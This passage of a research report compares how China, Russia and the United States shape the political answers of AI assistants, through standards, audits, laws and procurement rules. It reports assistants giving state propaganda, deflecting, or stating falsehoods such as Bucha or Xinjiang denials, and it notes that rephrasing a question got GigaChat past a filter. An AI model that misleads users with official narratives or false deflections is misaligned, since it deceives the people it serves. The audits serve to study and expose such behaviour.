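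Supervision continues after the filing. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against "the abuse of AI technology", and its public report lists what companies changed. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 improved the software it uses to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### The national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains in detail how to test whether a model upholds socialist values, which the measures don't do. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its stated uses include the filing process, so a company that ignores it risks being denied permission to launch. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

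An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of socialist core values, has eight entries. They include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and poor accuracy in fields like medicine. The standard then sets numerical tests:

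- **Data sources.** The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection.
- **Keywords.** The company keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, and updates it at least weekly.
- **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk.
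- **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should decline and 500 that it should answer. The model must decline at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some on China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore cannot pass with an assistant that refuses all questions about Chinese politics. It has to train the model to give answers that the regulator will accept, which gives developers a reason to replace refusals with the official position.

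The 90% pass rate applies to the model's own output before any filtering. Developers can't meet it with a keyword filter on the company's servers, so they have to work on the training data or post-training, and the results carry over to any open-weight version.

It is uncertain how strictly the regulator applies these requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so fast. Earlier reports suggest demands well above the published minimum. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, cites a 2024 account in which the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model should decline. About half of those prompts concerned political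 ideology and criticism of the Party.

### The government's justification

Officials present these rules as safety regulation. The introduction to the standard describes generative AI as useful but a source of many new cybersecurity risks that make a safety baseline urgent. Most of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, since many countries have laws against discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal data. The measures are also meant to encourage innovation and protect privacy.

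Defenders of the rules can also point out that every country prohibits some speech. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. But they count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. The clause on the national image is hard to defend by that test, because an accurate account of a massacre that the state ordered its army to carry out would harm that image.

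### Newspapers and assistants compared

The rules for assistants follow the steps of Chinese press control fairly closely.

| Step | Newspaper | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Publication licence and an approved state or party sponsor | Security assessment and filing with the CAC |
| Instructions | Directives on what to print, play down or leave out | List of 31 risks, which the company turns into keywords and test questions |
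| Supplied text | Scripted articles that newspapers must print | Approved text collections that developers may use |
| Checking | Editors review copy before publication | Tests on samples of answers, plus filters on questions and answers |
| Correction | Authorities discipline editors or suspend the paper | The CAC orders changes, fines the company or closes the service |

The largest difference is that a propaganda directive can name an event and the approved wording, while the standard names categories and leaves each company to work out what falls under them. Pan and Xu describe the same delegation on Chinese social media, where companies remove content and the CAC monitors them. A company that has to guess may well block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it declined, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise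 Mao Zedong, though few travel editors would drop an article for that reason.

Companies that run assistants can also penalize users for what they enter. The standard requires companies to set and announce limits on "illegal or unhealthy" input and to suspend service to users who exceed them. Newspaper publishers have no comparable way of knowing what their readers wonder about.

Ownership also differs, because a private company can own an assistant without taking state money. State Media Monitor's closest level is Captured Private, but that level assumes the state controls an outlet through contracts or advertising. In China, the law alone is enough to give the government control over political answers.

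### Text from party media

Party newspapers supply text for training. Ball and Hackemann report that the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" of material that party leaders consider safe for AI models. In 2023, Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets.

The standard's rules on training data mainly specify what companies must remove. They do not require companies to train on the approved collection, and its existence does not show that companies do. Companies may use foreign text, including text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. They must also comply when website owners ask crawlers to stay away, so a Chinese developer who follows the standard loses access to the same independent journalism that American developers are losing.

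Political content also appears in the tests developers use to measure progress. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) looks at CMMLU and C-Eval, two tests built from real Chinese exam questions on subjects such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. Most of the questions test a model's knowledge of China, but CMMLU also has a "security study" section with questions on China's armaments and American military strategy. The China Media Project distinguishes such material from efforts to correct cultural bias.

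### Refusal, deflection and the official position

An assistant can avoid giving an independent answer by declining, changing the subject or stating the government's view. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and three Chinese assistants (DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie). One was about the differing views on the events of June 1989, when the army violently ended the pro-democracy protests around Tiananmen Square.

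- **Refusal.** Doubao and Ernie declined to answer.
- **Deflection.** DeepSeek praised the Party's development goals and did not mention the events.
- **Official position.** None of the three gave it. An assistant that did would have defended the crackdown as necessary for stability.
- **Balanced answer.** ChatGPT set out the official account, the international condemnation and the differences between generations in how much people know.

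The same assistants responded differently when Zhang asked why the Party suppresses dissent. DeepSeek answered that the authorities restrict dissent only when it threatens stability or security. Doubao treated the question as misinformation, and Ernie denied any suppression. The responses probably differed because the government has a public argument about dissent that it wants people to hear, but prefers that nobody discuss 1989 at all. The government also wants people to hear its position on Taiwan. When the online magazine Lingua Sinica asked about the island, the assistant of the Chinese company Z.ai repeated the official line that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times".

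Deflection can look like an ordinary answer. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it said the government manages the internet by law to create a "clean space", but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Users can at least learn from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, whereas those who have never heard of Liu would have no reason to check this false description.

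### What audits of current models find

On 28 September 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. A grading system sorted the answers into balanced explanations, statements of the party position, evasions and refusals. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the study, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 70% of cases, and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, in 92%.

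Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with the Chinese developers, so it gains commercially from a wide gap. It also chose the questions and defined balance. It published its method and sample answers, so others can check the work, and 30% of Claude's answers failed the test, which suggests a demanding standard. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers.

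The six models fail in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. When Waight and colleagues tested the same model with different questions for *Model Audit*, it refused 22.5% of them, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.8%. Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions, and a high rate alone does not show that a model is censored.

Refusal has also become less common among Chinese models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an audit for the evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. The standard's limit on refusals would encourage this behaviour, although the audit did not test whether the standard caused it.

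Ozerov also found Chinese models that criticise the Chinese government. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers. In Lingua Sinica's test, however, the earlier GLM-4.7 tended to stop both its visible reasoning and its answer as soon as it came to a sensitive element, such as a mention of activists. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) tested a GLM model that Mistral offers to its customers and found propaganda or refusals in 64% of answers in Chinese and 47% in English. These tests used different versions, questions and services, so they cannot show a trend, but their results rule out a single verdict on Chinese models, or even on GLM.

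Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. By that definition, an accurate answer about falling poverty could count as leaning toward China, because the scale measures distance from a particular political outlook rather than accuracy.

Chinese models can bring Chinese politics into answers about other countries. When Aleph Alpha asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to the internet as a way to keep society stable. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) tested this more widely in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, asking about human rights, opposition and minorities in other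 countries. Moonshot's Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messages in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers didn't mention the country in question. CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers the switch, whichever country the user names.

Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of answers from an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. It attributes this to about 3,500 examples from DeepSeek and Qwen models, which made up less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples used in the model's later training. So few examples could still have an effect if they were concentrated on a few political subjects, but a firm conclusion would require retraining the model without them.

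### Language, culture or censorship

Chinese and American models might differ even without government censorship, because they learned from different societies. Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, which has its own conventions of politeness and indirectness, and they build products for Chinese customers. They may also have had less money or computing power.

Pan and Xu tested these explanations with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The models date from 2023, except for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which they tested in 2025.

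| Model | Origin | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between the two languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data alone cannot explain the refusals. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because what a model learned from Chinese text can also affect its English answers.

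Thirty of the questions concerned less sensitive subjects, on which a censored Chinese search engine returned information. Chinese companies' models refused these much less often than the rest. If the cause were weaker technology or more cautious customers, the models should have refused both groups about as often, so the difference counts against those explanations. It does not count against an explanation based on censored training data. Censors have removed sensitive material from the Chinese web for decades, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on the sensitive subjects.

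How a model fails helps to separate these possibilities. A model trained on little text about Liu Xiaobo may invent a Japanese scientist without being taught to. Missing text less easily explains why a model apologises and declines, or why Ernie Bot's app tells the user to change the topic and then erases the conversation. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, services that pass registration probably combine post-training toward socialist values with a keyword filter. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese assistants by Reporters Without Borders, found nearly identical replies on human rights and the political system however the testers phrased the question, which resembles a prepared answer more than a cultural habit.

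The ChatGLM version in Pan and Xu's study came out before the interim measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This is only weak evidence that regulation increased refusals, because it rests on a single earlier model and ChatGLM's academic origins may account for its openness. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

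The best evidence for the language explanation comes from models that Chinese law does not govern. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and 15 expressed measurably different positions in the two languages. Mendès France found an extreme case in Mistral Medium, a French model. Asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, it denied their existence or simply answered no in 69 of 70 replies, but it never did so in French or English. Mistral has no duty to uphold socialist values, so these answers most likely come from the Chinese text the model was trained on.

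But American models gave such denials in only 2 of 138 replies, so a developer can avoid the problem. Ozerov likewise found that most models, including American ones, favoured China more in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in English. The differences were much larger in Chinese models. He suspected that models infer from the user's language what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a system prompt stating that the model worked inside a company in a given country. Some models then favoured China more when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States.

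Language and censorship are hard to treat as competing explanations. Chinese text carries the official line partly because the government controls the press, and a model that adapts to a mainland user reproduces what mainland media are allowed to print. Training text and adaptation don't explain the fixed refusals, the erased conversations and the official answers that Chinese models also give in English. Regulation of the companies explains these best.

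## Russia: silence and official narratives in Alice and GigaChat

Russia had no general law on AI until July 2026. Its two main assistants, Alice from the internet company Yandex and GigaChat from the bank Sber, were already cautious about politics, because Russian criminal law made some answers dangerous for the companies. Some tests of these assistants found mainly refusals, one found mainly official narratives in Russian, and one found little of either.

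### Owners and wartime law

The Russian state has long held a majority stake in Sber, formerly called Sberbank. Yandex, which runs a search engine and Alice, had a Dutch parent company until 2024. The parent then sold the Russian business to a consortium of Russian investors in a multi-billion-dollar deal, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine*. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an advocacy article by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, says both companies have "state participation" but gives no shareholdings.

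Yandex complied with state demands before its ownership changed. In 2021, a Russian court ordered search engines not to show results for "Smart Voting", an opposition campaign to coordinate votes against the ruling party. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (2022) found that Google and Yandex both still returned results for the campaign on the eve of that September's election, but Yandex removed links to the opposition's own pages about it.

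By State Media Monitor's criteria, Sber resembles a State Managed outlet, because the state owns it but most of its income comes from banking. Yandex is closer to Captured Private, although the pressure on it, as in China, comes more from the law than from state contracts or advertising.

Russia amended its Criminal Code in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, public opposition to the military campaign is now an offence, with sentences of up to 15 years. The code also punishes "fakes" about the army. The Kremlin claims that Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in early 2022. A Russian who publishes an accurate account of Bucha therefore risks prison, and a company whose assistant gives the same account to millions of people has reason to worry.

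The law also changes what models learn. Russian-language web pages about the war disproportionately carry the state's view, because people who disagree with it risk prosecution. TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian text by topic for this reason.

### Fixed refusals

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but the two Russian models, GigaChat Max Preview and YandexGPT 4 Lite, refused very often in Russian. They refused most often when the person was born in Russia. YandexGPT, the model family behind Alice, also refused often in Spanish.

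The researchers sorted refusals by their likely cause. An error message, or the same text in reply to many different questions, suggests a separate filter. A refusal that is worded differently each time more likely comes from the model's own training. GigaChat and YandexGPT both returned fixed texts. Among the other 12 models, only Baidu's did so, and rarely. YandexGPT also produced many refusals in varying words, so a filter probably does not explain all of its refusals. Some of the varied refusals may be harmless, since the count includes answers in which a model said it did not know the person.

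Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted it as "soft censorship" when a model didn't mention a crime that at least 80% of the models linked to a person. YandexGPT had one of the higher rates in English, but so did Anthropic's Claude, and both wrote shorter answers than most. The models were also mainly Western, which could make a non-Western model look more evasive than it is.

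The independent outlets Holod and Meduza collected examples of the fixed replies in January 2025 for Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’*. When asked in Russian who started the war in Ukraine, YandexGPT replied that the internet had many sites on the topic and suggested a Yandex search. It gave the same reply about the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. GigaChat answered questions about 24 February 2022, Navalny and Russia's political regime with a paragraph stating that language models have no opinions and that certain topics were "temporarily restricted". When Meduza asked about Navalny again, GigaChat suggested trying again in an hour.

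These blocks were easy to get around. GigaChat returned its fixed text when Meduza asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When Meduza instead described the photograph of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing, GigaChat replied that the army had crushed the protests and killed many civilians. The first question probably triggered a filter that the second did not.

### Seven questions about the war

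Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian policy analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an EU-funded audit in January 2026. It asked Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Russian disinformation on the war, such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre or hosted secret bioweapons laboratories. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that Alice refused 86% of the questions in English. In Russian it refused none and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers. In Ukrainian it mostly either refused or repeated the Kremlin's narratives.

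The audit used seven questions, so 86% is six answers and DeepSeek's 29% in Russian is two. One different answer would have changed any of these percentages by 14 points, so the audit is too small to show how often Alice repeats official narratives in general. The difference between Alice's languages is more reliable than the percentages, because a change from six refusals to none on the same questions is unlikely to be chance.

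Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's screen while it answered the Bucha question in English. Alice began with an accurate answer, which a refusal then replaced. The refusal read "There are topics on which I may be mistaken. It's better to stay silent," as translated in *Censored AI*, an article that the Lithuanian civil-resistance group Res Publica republished from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center.

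In *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, Samokhodskyi calls Alice an "information weapon", and the headline describes it as "trained to lie". His description of the method, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is more cautious and states that the audit does not aim to prove intent or infer causes. In the recording, the model produced accurate text, which an output filter apparently then removed, so the recording shows little about training. A filter that only replaces text with a refusal cannot produce an argument that Ukraine started the war, so Alice's false answers in Russian need another explanation. Post-training, a system prompt or articles retrieved from Russian news sites could each explain them.

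### The downloadable GigaChat

Sber has released some GigaChat models for anyone to download. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on an early generation, distinguishes these open models from the proprietary versions that Sber keeps updating and offers through a website and a Telegram bot. A downloaded copy runs without whatever filters and instructions Sber uses on its own servers.

An informal check of one such copy, the 702-billion-parameter preview of GigaChat 3, found few refusals and little slant. Claude wrote 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia, GigaChat was asked each one in English and Russian, and Claude assessed the answers. In English, GigaChat refused two questions and showed no pro-Russian bias. In Russian, it refused three and gave three answers with a pro-Russian bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested for comparison, also gave three biased answers in Russian. Alibaba's Qwen3,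 tested on 21 questions sensitive in China, favoured the Chinese government in 19 answers in each language.

This was a quick test with one model as judge, and nobody checked the labels by hand. But the gap between 3 answers and 19 would remain even with a good deal of scoring error.

*Friend or Foe?* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model made for Russian speakers follows the Kremlin. It tested four open models, built on the same base but trained further for different language communities, on ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Russian-oriented model rejected the Russian narratives most firmly, while a Ukrainian-oriented one resisted them least when questioned in Russian.

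### Why the tests disagree

| | Noels and colleagues | Policy Genome | Check of GigaChat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GigaChat Max Preview, YandexGPT 4 Lite | Alice | GigaChat 3 preview |
| Form | Models with company filters | Consumer product | Downloaded model |
| Questions | Descriptions of 2,371 political figures | Seven on the war | 21 on subjects sensitive in Russia |
| In Russian | Very high refusal rates | No refusals, six official narratives | Three refusals, three biased answers |
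| In English | Lower refusal rates | Six refusals | Two refusals, no biased answers |

GigaChat's results probably differ mainly because Sber's public service and the downloaded model behave differently. The public service returned fixed texts about the war in January 2025, while the downloaded model answered most questions. The downloaded model, GigaChat 3, is also a newer generation, so Sber may have changed the training. Separating these explanations would require asking the public service and the downloaded model the same questions on the same day.

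Alice's answers in Russian are harder to explain, because Russian web text alone doesn't seem to account for them. That text could have supplied the official narratives, and *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of a question also changes American models' assessments of the war. But if Russian text were enough, the downloaded GigaChat should have repeated the narratives about as often as Alice did, and it gave few biased answers. This suggests that Yandex made Alice more likely to repeat them, either through further training and instructions or through the sources Alice retrieves.

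The two larger tests also differ on language, with most refusals in Russian in one and in English in the other. The type of question partly explains this. A filter triggered by the names of Russian politicians would produce many refusals in the first test but might never block a question about bioweapons laboratories.

The date of the test may matter as much. In January 2025, when asked in Russian who started the war, YandexGPT sent the user to a search engine. A year later, according to Res Publica, Alice answered the same question in Russian with an account of a "coup d'état" in 2014 and a war that Ukraine began. Yandex may have replaced the refusal with an official answer for its home market and kept the older refusals in English. However, the January 2025 test was informal, and a model and the assistant built on it can behave differently.

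### The complaint of May 2024

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, told a forum he was surprised that Alice and Marusia, an assistant from the social network VKontakte, refused to answer questions about Bucha and the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions that Russia claims. "Why do our new tools hesitate to answer?" he asked. He had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it set out both sides. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* reports his remarks, based on the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*.

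Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the question was the best the company could do for now. He said the authorities would most likely have banned Alice if it had answered badly. Igor Ashmanov, a member of the council, objected to any ambiguity and said a child who asks about Bucha should get one answer, not a choice between two accounts. Earlier that month, Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about the seizure of Russian assets and about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

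On this evidence, Yandex used refusals to protect itself, and the officials saw them as a failure. An assistant built as a propaganda tool would have given the officials the answer they wanted. Yandex had a practical reason to use a fixed text instead, since a language model generates new wording for each answer and one wrong sentence about the army could lead to prosecution.

Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, fits this explanation. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that Kandinsky blocked 49% of prompts about the war, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none. Kandinsky even blocked some prompts for the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities by Russian forces, the Kremlin's own term, although a system that promoted the official line would have accepted them.

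The company's motive matters less to a user who asks about Bucha and gets no answer. In Roberts's distinction between removal and flooding, a company that refuses out of fear still removes information for the state. Fear also explains why GigaChat avoided subjects that are sensitive only for an ally, such as Xi Jinping's supposed resemblance to Winnie the Pooh. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center sees a tacit agreement that Russian and Chinese models will protect each other's governments, but a cautious company might block any mention of a friendly head of state without such an agreement.

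China's national standard already addresses the officials' complaint by limiting refusals. Russia had no such limit in 2024 and relied on public criticism. Alice's answers in 2026 are consistent with that criticism having worked, though no published evidence shows that Yandex changed them because of it. Res Publica reports that the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, a state university, later ranked Alice first among assistants for agreement with "national values".

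### Testing models for traditional values

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes "traditional values" as the Kremlin's shorthand for a programme that includes Orthodox Christianity and strong state authority, which Vladimir Putin adopted after the election protests of 2011 and 2012.

On 11 July 2025, Russia and Belarus announced plans for a joint AI system based on these values. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Sergei Glazyev, the secretary of the two countries' Union State, promised a system people could trust for "objective information". He warned that foreign models could manipulate the young. Ynetnews' *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West* describes only the start of development, although its headline suggests a finished product. No release appears to have followed by early December 2026.

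The State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed Law 243-FZ on supporting AI development on 8 July 2026, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported its publication later that month. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two official statuses, effective from 1 March 2027. A sovereign model is one that a Russian company develops at every stage and can reproduce in full, including its training. A national model may use foreign components with an open licence.

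Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions that both share:

- the Russian state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half of the votes in the company;
- the model produces its answers and stores its data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country;
- the model has passed a check of its compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

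The provision on foreign components may matter to Yandex. According to Res Publica, Sber's head, German Gref, accused Yandex in July 2026 of building YandexGPT-5 on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex denied this. A model based on Qwen could still qualify as national. It might also reproduce Chinese official positions, as Nvidia's model apparently did after training on a small number of Chinese examples.

The check is voluntary, and a company that passes gains access to state support and procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*. The law creates no new penalties, but the government can reserve certain uses, including in state information systems and finance, for sovereign and national models. RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) notes that systems already using other models are exempt until September 2032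 if they keep their data in Russia. A company could therefore offer the public an assistant without official status, at the risk of losing state customers.

In November 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for the check. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would test the models at the state's expense. Companies would disclose each model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access through an API. The institute would compare the answers with reference material, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would publish its test questions and update them at most once a year.

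Under the Chinese standard, companies write and run many of their own tests. The Russian draft gives that work to a state institute, so companies have less to guess. But developers could also train on the published questions and pass more easily without changing their models much. China's pass rate applies to unfiltered output, whereas answers collected through a company's own interface may have gone through its filter.

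TV Rain's account mentions no limit on refusals. If the final rules have none, a model that returns a fixed text about Bucha might pass, and the assistants could keep refusing as often as they did when Fadeyev complained. If the reference material contains official answers and refusals are marked wrong, companies that want state contracts will have to train their models to give those answers.

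## The United States: federal neutrality rules and Grok

Russia's new law offers state customers to companies whose models pass a values check. The United States federal government also sets political conditions on the models it buys. But private companies own the leading American assistants, and the First Amendment generally stops the government from telling them what to say to the public. The best-documented political changes to an American assistant were to Grok, and they came from inside Elon Musk's xAI, the company that makes it.

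### The order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in images. The order then sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models:

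- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

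The order binds the heads of federal agencies, including the military departments and government-owned corporations. It applies to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

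The neutrality principle is weaker than it sounds, because vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, takes this to mean that a company counts as neutral if it publishes its system prompt (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare). The text does not make clear whether a model with an openly partisan prompt would still be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool.

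Rozenshtein also points out that the order does not define DEI in its list of legal terms. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jewish World Review that the order itself is not neutral because it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones.

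### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The guidance restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance there.

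Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles, and at least one summary document about the model, its training data or the wider system. Such summaries often describe the training, the known risks and the test scores. If an agency wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, it can also ask for:

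- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
- the types of output that filters restrict;
- the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests;
- any training outside the United States, and the country where it took place;
- any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

An agency would learn from the last two items whether a developer had adapted a model to Chinese law, which ordinary users can rarely find out. But agencies don't have to ask for them, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish the answers.

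Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the principles but objects that vendors test their own models and decide how much detail to give. User complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers had already signed contracts.

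### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy applied the order strictly. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the department treats compliance with the principles as a condition of winning a contract and being paid, and its clause covers subcontractors at every level.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, started with similar terms and then softened them. Its March 2026 draft wrote both principles into the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the principles among the disputed points.

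The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks vendors only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. In effect, the GSA kept most of the truth-seeking principle and gave up most of the neutrality principle. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

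Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar whose article describes the Energy Department's clause, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was less sure. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports her saying that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that an official could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content the government dislikes.

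On 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order and the OMB guidance is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Pentagon's templates for solicitations and contracts, which buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A vendor may therefore face different neutrality terms depending on which agency is buying.

### The government as customer

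The legal argument for the order starts from the government's right to speak. A government may hold a viewpoint and prefer products that suit it when buying for its own use. Rozenshtein cites *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court in 1991 let the government fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion, although such counselling is normally protected speech. Although a company has no right to a federal contract, it has a right not to lose one through a violation of its free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes Rozenshtein's overall view, from Lawfare, that the order is "likely constitutional" and its principles are reasonable, if imperfectly worded.

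He would be more worried if the terms greatly affected what the general public sees, because that could support a First Amendment challenge. He thinks such effects are unlikely because the order covers only the models that agencies buy, and a company can easily write a separate system prompt for the government. Removing an ideology from a base model trained on much of the internet would be far harder.

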